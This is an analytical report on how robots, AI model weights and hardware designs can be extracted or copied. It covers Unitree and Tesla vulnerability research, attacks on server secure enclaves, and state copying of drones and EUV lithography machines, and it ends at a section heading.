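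Unitree, or someone who had broken into its systems, could use the installed equipment to learn much more than the confirmed data reveal. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, had already called the Go1 service a "direct national security threat".

A laboratory that wants to study a robot in secret can keep it offline, while an ordinary customer who wants updates and voice functions probably will not. Unitree therefore learns more through the link about ordinary customers than about secretive laboratories, which it has more reason to watch.

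### Shared secrets and shared mistakes

When robots share a key, an attacker who extracts it from one robot has the key for the whole fleet. Suppose that extracting a key takes two weeks (an invented figure). Extracting a separate key from each of the roughly 5,000 humanoids that Unitree shipped in 2025 would take about 190 years of work and require access to every robot, whereas extracting a shared key would take two weeks and require only one robot.

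Robots running the same software also share its programming mistakes, and giving each robot its own key would not remove them. Separate keys would keep strangers from exploiting the wireless flaw, but AHA! points out that a legitimate user could still gain more control than the setup function should allow. Unitree would also have to correct the program and get the update to every owner.

Updates can have the same weakness. In February 2026 Makris reported that Unitree protects its firmware updates with values contained in the robots' software. Someone who knows these values can make an altered update that a robot accepts as genuine. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) suggests using digital signatures instead. The maker would sign each update with a private key that never leaves the company. The robot would store only a public key, which can check a signature but not create one, so opening the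 robot would not reveal how to forge an update.

The flaw appeared to affect all of Unitree's models on sale at the time. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), there was no publicly documented way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge, so the main risk was from people who already had access to a robot. AHA! chose not to notify Unitree, citing "past hostility to vulnerability disclosure communications". That may be understandable after the events of 2025, but it gave Unitree no chance to prepare a fix before publication.

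### Robots from other makers

Unitree's security record looks bad partly because so many people examine its robots. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on them because they are available and affordable. A maker whose robots researchers can't buy may have just as many flaws but far fewer publicly reported ones.

In March 2026 Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published *Hacking Consumer Robots in the AI Era*, a study of three products from other Chinese and Taiwanese makers. They used an AI agent under human supervision and reported 38 flaws: nine in a Hookii lawnmower, 12 in a Hypershell exoskeleton that helps people walk, and 17 in a HOBOT window cleaner. They did not confirm every flaw with a working attack.

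The Hookii mower is the clearest example outside Unitree of a flaw that affects a whole fleet. Every Hookii mower contained the same credentials. With these and a default password on the maker's server, the team could see 267 connected mowers and confirmed that it could send them commands. The mower also reported its location every 30 seconds without encryption, and its own mobile connection bypassed the owner's home network.

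The AI agent needed about seven hours for the three robots, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts. These were not controlled measurements, and a separate human team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours. Alias also develops the agent. Still, if studying a robot takes hours rather than weeks, a buyer needs less expertise to benefit from one.

The team tried to contact all three makers. Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". *Certifying Ghosts*, a paper from July 2026, uses the mower and the G1 again to argue for automated defences. It cites the earlier attacks as its evidence on the undefended robots, so it is weak evidence on whether later updates fixed the flaws.

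DJI handled a comparable case better. In February 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, which then gave him owner access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could have watched through their cameras and listened through their microphones (Lichtenberg 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). Azdoufal reported the flaw, and DJI released a fix. DJI also apparently paid him $30,000, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*. Other security problems remained after the first updates.

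Security practices also vary among makers of legged robots. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* lists cryptographically signed firmware for one commercial robot dog and only limited firmware protection for another. The Chinese humanoid maker UBTECH invites researchers to report flaws and aims to release fixes within 90 days of confirming them, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. The policy does not prove that the company meets this deadline.

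### Finding a flaw and using it

Most of these researchers started with a product they could examine freely. Attackers who use the results often need much less.

| Flaw | What researchers examined | What an attacker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Go1 remote access | Their own Go1s | The access key and a robot that is online |
| Wireless setup | Unitree robots and firmware | To be within Bluetooth range |
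| G1 outer encryption | Alias's G1 | Another G1's configuration files |
| Unitree firmware updates | Unitree's update software | Access to the robot or its update process |
| Hookii shared credentials | One mower | An internet connection |
| DJI server permissions | One vacuum and its link to DJI | An internet connection and an accepted login |

Physical access was most useful for finding the flaws. Once somebody had found the flaw in the Go1 or the mower, an attacker could reach other people's robots from another country. The maker could close these two routes by changing keys or correcting its servers, without recalling any robots. The wireless flaw is harder to remove because each robot needs an update.

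These studies mostly concern stored secrets and flaws shared across the fleet. They do not show that anyone could manufacture a G1 after opening one, and they contain little evidence about how well its onboard AI models are protected.

Researchers sometimes do not need the robot itself. HOBOT's phone app contained credentials for the cloud service behind its window cleaners, and Hypershell left its exoskeleton's firmware open for anyone to download. An export control on either machine would not have stopped someone abroad from getting that information online.

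## Tesla's driving computer and protected server chips

Cars provide better evidence than the Unitree studies of how well a machine can protect its AI models from its owner. Tesla's driving-assistance system, Autopilot, runs trained models on a computer inside each car, and Tesla can spend far more on protecting them than most robot makers can. Like a robot's owner, a Tesla owner can remove the computer and work on it for as long as they like.

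### How a device hides data from its owner

Secure boot is meant to ensure that a device runs only the maker's software. The main chip first runs a small program that nobody can change after manufacture. That program checks the maker's digital signature on the next program before starting it, that program checks the one after it, and so on until the whole system is running. If an owner swaps in an altered program, the signature no longer matches and the device should not start.

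Encrypted storage protects data while the device is off. Anyone who copies the storage gets unreadable data, unless the key is stored with it. Makers therefore often have each processor calculate the key from a secret number unique to that chip, so a copy of the storage can't be decrypted on another machine. The inner encryption layer on Unitree's G1 humanoid similarly depends on the individual robot's hardware.

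But a running device has to decrypt its software and models, just as the G1 has to decrypt its configuration. To protect the decrypted data, chip makers offer trusted execution environments, also called secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a processor that other programs, even the operating system, cannot read. These environments also support attestation, in which the processor signs a statement about the software it is running. A company can check that signature remotely before it sends the machine any secrets.

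Binding keys to one chip protects model weights less than it protects passwords. A maker can give each robot a different password, but the weights are usually the same in every unit of a design, so extracting them from one robot is enough, as with a shared key. The weights are also easy to carry away, since a model with three billion of them, at two bytes each, takes up 6 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory card.

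### What researchers extracted from Autopilot

In December 2023 Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob of TU Berlin presented a physical attack that gave them full control of an Autopilot computer. According to the abstract of their Chaos Computer Club talk, *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), they could extract any code and user data from it. They also obtained the computer's unique key, which identifies it to Tesla's servers.

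The researchers told Tesla about the vulnerability and assumed that it affected all the company's vehicles. According to Aussiedlerbote's *Security vulnerability discovered in the autopilot system*, which relays a Der Spiegel report, competitors could use the information to replicate a significant part of the system. That is plausible for the software already in the car, but a competitor would still lack Tesla's training data and would have to adapt the models to different cameras and a different processor.

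Extraction also has legitimate uses. According to the abstract, Tesla's protections keep outsiders from accessing camera recordings and sensor data that could help them investigate crashes.

It is unclear how much Tesla changed in response. In August 2023 the same team had published an attack on the car's entertainment computer that let owners unlock features they had not paid for. *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers* reports that Tesla quickly stopped this, but had not publicly responded to the Autopilot result when the article appeared.

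Tesla's newer Autopilot computer, Hardware 4, came out in 2023. *Glitching AP4*, a later talk by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, reported that much the same attack worked on it, with more effort, and that they found "no new mitigations". Tesla had probably finished designing Hardware 4 before it heard about the original attack, so this is weak evidence about how the company responded.

Hardware 4 protects the weights separately. The car downloads them in encrypted form and decrypts them only inside its AI processor's protected memory. Kühnapfel and colleagues still list the key to the weights among the things an attacker could extract, and they single out the weights as intellectual property at risk. They do not report running Tesla's models on another computer. The chip's most basic keys seemed to be safe, and the researchers advise designers to handle keys in dedicated hardware wherever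 possible. They also think the opportunity for outside analysis is shrinking, which suggests that they expect makers to improve their protections.

*Three Glitches to Rule One Car* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, describes how the team compromised three subsystems of a connected electric car's computer.

An attacker may not need the car to find a way into its computer. Tesla's older Autopilot 2 and 2.5 computers contain the same Nvidia processor as the Magic Leap One, an augmented-reality headset. The Chaos Computer Club's *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* announces a talk by someone who broke into the headset and then into some of the Tesla computers. Robot makers also buy processors that other companies use, such as the Rockchip processor in the G1, so a flaw in a robot's start-up protection may first be found in a different product.

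### Why makers may underrate the owner

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) identifies a reason carmakers might neglect physical attacks. The industry's main cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, includes three example methods for rating how feasible an attack is. Two of them give the lowest rating to every attack that requires physical access, regardless of the protection. Extracting a key shared by the whole fleet through an unlocked engineering port gets the same rating as extracting a key from an independently tested security chip.

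The third method can give the same attack any of its four ratings, depending mostly on who the attacker is and whether somebody has published the technique. The first attacker may need weeks or months to study a chip, but later attackers can repeat the published work much faster. Breier and Hou therefore want companies to base their ratings on these later attackers. They also want companies to treat the owner, and a laboratory with a spare unit, as attackers with unlimited time.

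Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on car components, including the one from TU Berlin. In eight, the researchers either obtained secrets or software common to many units or defeated a check that other protections depended on. Seven involved a start-up, update, diagnostic or engineering function, while only four attacked the encryption itself. Breier and Hou chose the ten studies deliberately, and all of them describe successes, so the counts do not show how often such attacks fail. The counts do suggest that a maker should check its engineering ports and shared keys before paying for stronger encryption.

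### The 2025 attacks on server chips

Trusted execution environments are now standard on servers. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) lists the main ones: Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Nvidia's Confidential Compute. Their makers promise that data stays secret even if an attacker has taken over the server's operating system. Cloud companies use them to assure customers that the company itself cannot read their data.

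In autumn 2025, academic teams with physical access to the servers defeated these protections. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM, and a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap. The hardware for the two attacks cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025).

Battering RAM could read and alter protected data on Intel servers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that on AMD servers it bypassed the fixes for an earlier attack and could plant a backdoor in a customer's virtual machine. WireTap worked against Intel's SGX. Both attacks worked only on servers with an older type of memory, so newer machines might still have been safe.

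TEE.fail, from the Georgia Tech and Purdue team, ruled out that possibility in October. It worked on servers with current memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines, according to The Hacker News. Nvidia's protection for AI chips relies on those Intel and AMD systems, so an attacker with the stolen keys could run AI work unprotected while a customer's checks still showed the protection in place. Other schemes that rely on a chip's signed statements, such as proposed location checks for AI chips, could have a similar problem if someone extracts their keys.

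The chip makers did not dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, meaning that Intel does not promise its products will resist them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix and refers readers to an earlier technical paper that states this limit.

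The researchers answer that physical access is a realistic danger on rented servers. According to KU Leuven, the attacker could be a maintenance worker at the data centre or a government carrying out surveillance, and Battering RAM would leave no trace. The weakness is in the hardware's design, so a software update cannot easily remove it. In his blog post *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier objected to the chip makers' reply, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

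The chip makers have a good case on the wording, since they had excluded physical attacks from the start, as Keysight confirms. But the company running a server can open it, so a product that protects data from that company sounds as if it protects against someone who can open the server. The marketing has hardly become more careful since then. Intel (2026) advertises "end-to-end protection for sensitive AI workloads".

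According to a passage quoted under Schneier's post, the weakness is a trade-off for speed. Early enclaves encrypted at most 256 megabytes of memory, so they could use a stronger form of encryption. Server chips now have to encrypt terabytes, and the stronger form would slow them down too much.

The same trade-off matters for robots. A special security chip can hold a few keys and resist much tampering, but it cannot run a model of several gigabytes. The weights have to pass through ordinary memory or a large protected area, where they are harder to defend. None of the three server attacks was tried on a robot's processor, and some of these processors may well be better protected than others. Still, a robot maker cannot assume that a chip with a "trusted execution environment" will withstand attacks by the robot's owner. It would have to ask the chip maker whether the protection is meant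 to cover physical attacks and who has tested it.

### Why some models run on the robot anyway

Makers could avoid most of this by keeping their models on servers, and many keep at least the largest ones there. It is difficult to fit the computing power for a model with billions of weights into a robot that has to carry its own battery. But a server's answer always describes the scene as it was when the camera took the picture, as *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) explains, and connections can slow down or drop out. (A vision-language-action model turns camera images and instructions into movements.)

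*Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that splits the work between a main model in the cloud and a small decoder on the robot, which turns the main model's output into movements. The engineers cut the main model's response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds, and the total delay from camera to movement was about 250 milliseconds. A robot walking at 1.5 metres per second covers about 37 centimetres in that time. The delay is acceptable for folding clothes but too long for a robot to catch itself when it trips. Somebody who extracted the decoder would still need the main model to interpret instructions.

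Three months later the company released a version that runs entirely on the robot. Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*, attributes this to the need for quick responses and to unreliable connections. After brief additional training on seven delicate tasks, such as zipping a lunch box, the local model succeeded about 68% of the time, compared with 80% for the flagship model and about 53% for the best earlier model that could run on a robot. A thief who got the local model would therefore have got most of the flagship's ability at this kind of work.

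In July 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a whole humanoid, and a new local model, On-Device 2. Developers can now adapt the local model to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with a few hours of training, usually from fewer than 200 examples (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). This makes the weights more useful to lawful users, but it would also help a thief, who would not need the kind of robot the model was trained on.

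Google DeepMind still restricts who gets these weights. Any developer can use Google's online service to access the reasoning model that plans a robot's tasks, but only early-access partners can get the models that produce movements. In 2025 the company said it was limiting access to the first local model to learn how people used it and how safe it was. The restriction also means the company knows who its testers are and can hold them to a contract. It would lose most of that control if it put the same model into thousands of robots on open sale.

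Other developers split the work between the robot and a remote computer. *ABot-N0* (2026) describes a navigation system whose planner runs on a server while the models that steer the robot run on board, so the robot can keep avoiding obstacles without a connection. The developers compressed the onboard model to make it fit, which reduced its performance by only 3%. *VLA-ULAP* (2026) proposes consulting a large remote model occasionally and letting a very small local one choose the movements in between. Both teams were trying to save time, power or computing, not to keep secrets, but a buyer who opened a robot built on the second plan would find much less of value in it than in one built on the first.

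A server also lets the maker see which accounts use a model and cut them off. However, customers' robots lose abilities when the connection fails or the maker goes out of business, and they have to send images from the premises to an outside server.

### Models that anyone can download

Developers have published the weights of some well-known models for controlling robot arms, including OpenVLA and Octo, and anyone can download them. As with Hypershell's firmware, an export control on the robot would not keep these weights from a foreign laboratory.

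Many commercial products are only partly secret. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, and On-Device 2 is based on them, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026). A thief would gain only the result of the extra training on robot data. That training may be the most expensive part to reproduce, because developers have to collect demonstrations on real machines, whereas text and pictures are plentiful.

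### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, is the standard reference on protecting model weights. It defines five security levels by which attackers a developer could probably stop, from the first, which should stop amateurs, to the fifth, which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

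RAND's "Securing AI Model Weights" lists unauthorised physical access as one of several broad ways to steal weights, alongside others such as hacking and recruiting insiders. It first recommends gathering all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, and it also recommends reducing the number of people who have access. A company that sells robots with onboard models does the opposite of both, because each sale gives another copy to someone it cannot monitor.

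Weights in a robot on open sale therefore seem unlikely to reach RAND's upper security levels, even with excellent encryption. This matters a great deal if a maker wants to ship its best model, but it need not matter if the model is small, openly available or soon out of date.

Nevo and colleagues also recommend trusted execution environments to protect weights while a model is running. The 2025 attacks weaken that advice where an attacker has physical access to the hardware, which is much easier to get in a buyer's laboratory than in a guarded data centre.

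## Machines copied by states from captured, bought or published designs

Hardware is much harder to copy than model weights, and outsiders easily mistake a good likeness for a good copy.

People mean at least three things when they say that a state has "copied" a machine. Copying its shape means building something that looks like the original, and photographs are often enough both to do this and to check it. Copying its performance means building something that works as well, such as an aircraft that flies as far and is as hard to see on radar, and only measurements or long use can establish this. Copying the ability to manufacture it means being able to keep producing the machine at a tolerable cost, from parts the producer can keep getting, and the evidence for this is output.

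Iran has copied a captured American drone, and the United States has copied an Iranian one. China is trying to reproduce a chip-making machine that nobody has been allowed to sell there. Unitree, a company rather than a state, based its robot dogs on openly published research that the US military had helped fund.

### The American drone that came down in Iran

The RQ-170 Sentinel is a reconnaissance drone that Lockheed Martin built for the US Air Force. It is a flying wing, an aircraft without a tail or separate body, a shape that helps hide it from radar. In December 2011 Iran announced it had brought one down in the east of the country. A few days later, state television showed the aircraft, apparently almost whole, with banners hiding its underside. President Barack Obama said the United States had asked for it back, and Iran refused.

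Iran said that its electronic-warfare specialists had taken control of the drone, while American officials blamed a malfunction for its loss. The cause hardly matters for copying, because either way Iran had unmonitored access to an aircraft that it could not have bought.

In May 2014 Iran's Revolutionary Guards exhibited what they described as a copy of the RQ-170 drone, next to the original. Iranian media published film of a copy in flight that November. In 2016 Iran presented the Saegheh, a smaller flying wing that it said could carry four guided bombs. This evidence all came from Iran, which had reason to exaggerate. Better evidence came in February 2018, when an Israeli helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that had entered Israeli airspace, and Israeli officers said its design was based on the RQ-170.

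It therefore took about two and a half years for Iran to show a copy and just over six for an opponent to confirm that a related aircraft could fly a real mission. That is a respectable achievement, because a flying wing has no tail to steady it. Even an aircraft of the right shape would crash without a flight computer making constant corrections.

It is much less clear whether the Iranian aircraft matched the original in other respects. Stealth depends partly on the outline, which anyone can see in a photograph, but also on the materials, the surface finish, and how well the engine's intake and exhaust are hidden. Iran has published no radar measurements that outsiders could check. Israel said that its air defences had tracked the 2018 drone from an early stage, which suggests that this one was not very stealthy, though a real RQ-170 might also have been tracked on the same route.

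Iran could take the camera apart and see how the Americans had arranged it, but to copy it, Iran would still have needed factories able to make the detectors and processors inside. Copying a jet engine would also have required special alloys and very precise machining for the hottest parts. Iran may have made the Saegheh smaller because it had to design the aircraft around an engine it could get.

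Iran may also have learned things from the captured RQ-170 that don't show in any later aircraft. In 2013 it released video that it said came from the drone's memory. If that is true, it had extracted some of the drone's secrets well before it showed a copy. Studying the materials and radar coatings could also have helped its air-defence engineers, even if Iran had never built a copy.

### The Iranian drone that the United States copied

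The Shahed-136, a propeller-driven Iranian drone with a triangular "delta" wing, is a far simpler machine. It flies one way and explodes at its target. The Jerusalem Post notes that Russia has used it extensively in Ukraine and that Iranian-backed militias have used it across the Middle East. When a weapon is sent abroad in such numbers, an opponent will eventually obtain one.

The American copy of the Shahed-136, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), comes from SpektreWorks in Phoenix, Arizona. US defence officials confirmed that it began with a damaged Shahed-136 the United States had obtained years earlier, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Marines Test LUCAS Shahed-136-Style One-Way Attack Drones at Yuma* (2025). American industry then adapted that drone's delta-wing layout.

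SpektreWorks also makes a target drone, the FLM 136, which air-defence crews use to practise against Shaheds. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* describes LUCAS as most likely an armed FLM 136. If so, the same design has served as a practice target, which has to look and fly like a Shahed, and as an attack drone, whose appearance doesn't matter as long as it reaches its target with a useful warhead.

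LUCAS went from concept to development in 18 months, according to SOAA's *The Rise of America's LUCAS Drone*, and appeared in public at the Pentagon in July 2025. The copy took much longer if measured from when the United States got its damaged Shahed, but there is little sign that engineers spent those earlier years struggling with the design. The Pentagon seems not to have wanted a drone like this until it had watched other countries use them.

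In early December 2025 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced a squadron of LUCAS drones under a new unit called Task Force Scorpion Strike. TWZ's *U.S. Deploys Shahed-136 Clones To Middle East As A Warning To Iran* describes it as the first operational unit with the weapon. On 16 December American personnel launched one of the drones from a warship, the USS Santa Barbara. According to DroneXL (2026), the United States first used LUCAS in combat on 28 February 2026, during US and Israeli strikes on military sites in Iran.

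The command said that the drones were "modeled after Iran's Shahed drones" and were now delivering "American-made retribution", according to Air Data News. It has therefore confirmed the design's origin, whereas reporters had to infer the M-81's origin from photographs.

It is harder to say how closely LUCAS matches the Shahed's performance, because SpektreWorks has not published detailed specifications. Some differences are deliberate. Small Wars Journal's *U.S. Deploys One-Way-Attack Drone Force To The Middle East* (2025) describes LUCAS as largely autonomous and able to take off from catapults, rocket-assisted rails or vehicles, and DroneXL adds that several can coordinate as a swarm. The Americans seem to have treated the Iranian airframe as a cheap starting point, and a copy does not have to match the original in every respect to do the job its owner wanted.

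The Shahed was worth copying mainly for its low price. The American copy, the LUCAS, costs about $35,000. The United States had long been able to build much more complicated aircraft, but few that it could afford to lose by the hundred. Bloomberg Government's *US Deploys Cheap Attack Drone Copied From Iranian Technology* (2025) calls the deployment a "tacit recognition" that American industry had lagged in cheap weapons. One squadron and a low unit price don't show that the industry can now build many thousands, and production on that scale is what made the Shahed so useful to Russia.

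### The chip-making machine that China could not buy

A Shahed has a small engine and a simple airframe. An extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which uses light of a very short wavelength to print the circuits of the most advanced chips, is at the other extreme. Only the Dutch company ASML makes commercial ones. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that each machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML relies on a network of 5,100 suppliers.

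Inside the machine, lasers hit drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turn them into a plasma that gives off the light. Mirrors focus the light, and a patterned mask gives it the shape of the circuit before it reaches a silicon wafer. The machine has to position the wafer with extreme precision thousands of times and waste very few chips.

In December 2025 Fanny Potkin of Reuters reported, in *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*, that China had a prototype EUV lithography machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Her main sources, two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, said that a team of former ASML engineers had finished it in early 2025 by reverse engineering ASML's technology. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese authorities and Huawei, which reportedly coordinates the work, did not respond to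 her.

ASML told Reuters that it had never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. The project instead obtained parts and recruited recently retired, Chinese-born engineers from ASML, at least one of whom received an identity card in a false name. A wider Chinese recruitment drive offered semiconductor experts abroad signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The sources said that reverse engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML engineers' knowledge.

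The parts came from older ASML machines and from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, and intermediaries sometimes hid the final buyer. According to Potkin's sources, the prototype also contained export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was unaware of this, and Nikon declined to comment. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them. A camera films each desk, and the graduates earn a bonus when they succeed.

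Reassembling a component is a clever test of understanding, but it is easier than making one because the worker still has the original parts. The mirrors are the clearest example of the difference. The German company Zeiss takes months to produce them, and the Chinese project has struggled to obtain any as good. Zeiss makes its EUV optics in a subsidiary that works exclusively with ASML, as Low and colleagues point out, so a buyer can't just order a set through a trading company.

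The Chinese prototype reproduces part of what ASML's machine does, but it looks quite different. ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus. The Chinese team tried and failed to match that size, then built a machine many times larger that fills nearly a whole factory floor.

How much of the EUV machine China has copied is disputed. The day after the Reuters report, van Gerven (2025) argued in *China's EUV "breakthrough"*, an editorial in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, that "prototype" was a generous word for it. He wrote that hundreds of laboratories could produce EUV light if they tried, but that the light is useless without proper optics and masks. He also noted that he had seen no mention of the stages that move the wafers or the instruments that measure the result. Potkin does discuss the optics, which one of her sources described as working but in need of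 a lot of refinement. Van Gerven's objection to the word "prototype" still stands, because nobody outside the project has seen the machine print anything.

### The Chinese machine in 2026

The prototype had still not exposed a wafer by August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Two Chinese research teams were working on stronger light sources. One, led by a former ASML engineer, converted 3.42% of its laser energy into usable light; a commercial machine needs about 5.5%. The other had reached about 100 watts, a sixth of the output of ASML's production sources. Reports also described a separate prototype, built around an intercepted light source from the ASML subsidiary Cymer, that had produced no chips either.

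In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented its own EUV light source, which it says has 90% Chinese components. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts its output at 15 watts, or about a fortieth of ASML's. The same month, the Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that Chinese EUV machines were in development but gave no timetable, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

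Forecasts of when China will succeed seem to contradict each other:

| Forecaster | What would count as success | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| UBS, a Swiss bank | A viable EUV machine | Not within a decade |
| Low and colleagues, by comparing machines | Large-scale commercial production | 2037–2039 |
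| Low and colleagues, by comparing industries | Large-scale commercial production | 2038–2044 |

The middle column resolves most of the disagreement. ASML had its first working prototype in 2001, but chips made with its machines went on sale only in 2019. China could print a few chips in 2030 and still need most of another decade to produce them in quantity.

Low and colleagues based their dates on ASML's history. They judged the Shenzhen prototype to be about as good as ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 or 2008. Large-scale production of the relevant chips began in 2020, 12 to 14 years later, and adding that gap to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. The method is crude, as they acknowledge, because it relies on a single company. For their estimate, UBS's analysts compared patents on light sources and lasers and found China about where ASML had been in 2004, according to TNW's *UBS says China is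 unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. That comparison leaves out the optics, where China seems to be furthest behind.

China has advantages that ASML lacked. ASML tried xenon as its plasma source before settling on tin, and a newcomer can skip the xenon work because the history is public. The Chinese state will pay for work that a private supplier would consider too risky, and Low and colleagues expect AI to speed up some of the research, though they call the size of this effect very uncertain. However, ASML developed its machines with the world's best chip makers, which ran them on production lines and reported what went wrong. Chinese chip makers have less experience and have been reluctant to use domestic machines.

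Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that some of China's announcements about EUV progress are meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. He told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that China drew attention some years ago with an older type of lithography machine, but that he has not heard of anyone using it in mass production.

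China is doing better with that older technology, deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, for which it has had complete machines to study. It imported about 180 between 2021 and 2024. In July 2026, reports named the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna as the maker of a Chinese version of the immersion type, which uses a thin layer of water to sharpen the image. The company planned to make five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML shipped 131 in 2025, according to Sterling in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*.

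This can't be credited to the imported machines alone, because DUV is also an easier technology than EUV, and no published evidence shows that Aishengna's machine is a copy of a particular ASML model. Japanese parts remain a bottleneck, and late deliveries limited the company to five machines, according to Tom's Hardware. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that UBS expects China to reach high-volume production of immersion machines in two to five years. If UBS is right, China will have mastered the DUV machines it could import long before EUV machines, which it has been unable to buy.

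People on the EUV project told Potkin that export restrictions had slowed China for years. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center, told Sterling that the same controls had "created a business case for Chinese lithography". Both are probably right. A chip maker that can't rely on getting or repairing a Dutch machine has a reason to accept a worse Chinese one, and its complaints will help the Chinese manufacturer improve.

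### The research behind Unitree's robot dogs

Unitree's most successful robot dogs drew on research that the US military funded and American universities published, according to *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs* (Martina, 2026). The Reuters report is based on interviews with a former defence official and three of the researchers.

Between 2010 and 2020 the US Army funded a research alliance that included the University of Pennsylvania, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Boston Dynamics. In 2016 researchers at Pennsylvania built a robot with motors in its legs and without the usual heavy central gearboxes, which made it better at sensing the ground and reacting to it. Their work built on earlier MIT research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2019 the MIT laboratory presented the Mini Cheetah, a small robot dog that could do backflips.

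Ben Katz, who helped to develop the Mini Cheetah, described its actuators in detail in his master's thesis. Within six months he found Chinese companies selling copies of them on AliExpress, which they could make without obtaining a Mini Cheetah.

Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, had followed this research for years. In his 2016 master's thesis at Shanghai University, he cited MIT's earlier Cheetah robots and the Pennsylvania paper, and called the MIT laboratory's contributions "pioneering". Unitree's Go1 came out in 2021, two years after the Mini Cheetah. Katz told Martina that the Go series' dimensions were almost identical to the Mini Cheetah's, "to the millimeter".

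Unitree did not respond to Reuters. It says on its website that it "independently developed the motors, reducers, controllers, and even some sensors" of its robot dogs. (A reducer is a set of gears that lowers a motor's speed to increase its force.) That claim is compatible with much of the researchers' account, since a company can follow a published layout and develop its own motors to fit it. It is harder to reconcile with dimensions that match to the millimetre, although the article gives no list of measurements that others could check.

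Gavin Kenneally, who worked on the Pennsylvania robot, went on to found Ghost Robotics, which competes with Unitree, so the researchers aren't entirely disinterested. But they do not accuse Unitree of theft, and Reuters found nothing underhanded in its use of the research. Joao Ramos, who worked at the MIT laboratory at the same time as Katz, said Unitree had copied the Mini Cheetah's shape, structure and design, but he also credited the company with the "proper engineering" needed to turn a research robot into a mass-produced one.

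A published design can make physical access unnecessary because an engineer can often learn more from it than from the machine. Someone who takes a robot apart can see which motor and gears its designers chose, but has to work out the reasoning behind them. A good thesis explains the choice, sets out the calculations, and may report what the designers tried without success. Any number of people can also read it on the day it appears, and its author can't recall it.

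Export controls do little to stop states from copying published designs. American rules generally exempt published research, and a licence requirement for finished robots would come too late. None of the robotics researchers who spoke to Reuters wanted such work kept secret. The Army's laboratory also defended publication, and Katz said that robotics had "advanced a lot" because cheap actuators became available. American laboratories shared in that benefit because they could buy the same parts.

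No thesis contained a way to make robot dogs cheaply by the thousand. Katz had decided against producing his actuators because he thought there would be no market. Unitree had makers of motors, gears and other components near its base in Hangzhou, though its robots also use some foreign parts. It sold more than 18,000 robot dogs in 2025, and its Go2 model costs $1,600. Ghost Robotics has shipped about 1,000 of its Vision 60 robots, which sell for more than $165,000. The Vision 60 is built for much rougher conditions than the Go2, so their prices aren't directly comparable, but the United States could buy four LUCAS attack drones for the price of one Vision 60.

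In September 2023 the US Army obtained a waiver from rules that favour American products so that it could buy two Go2s, because it could not get enough American robots "of a satisfactory quality". Reuters could not establish whether the Army bought them. Later that month US Marines attached a rocket launcher to a Go1 in an exercise, 13 months after Intellect Machines had shown much the same combination near Moscow.

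### Where shape, performance and manufacturing come apart
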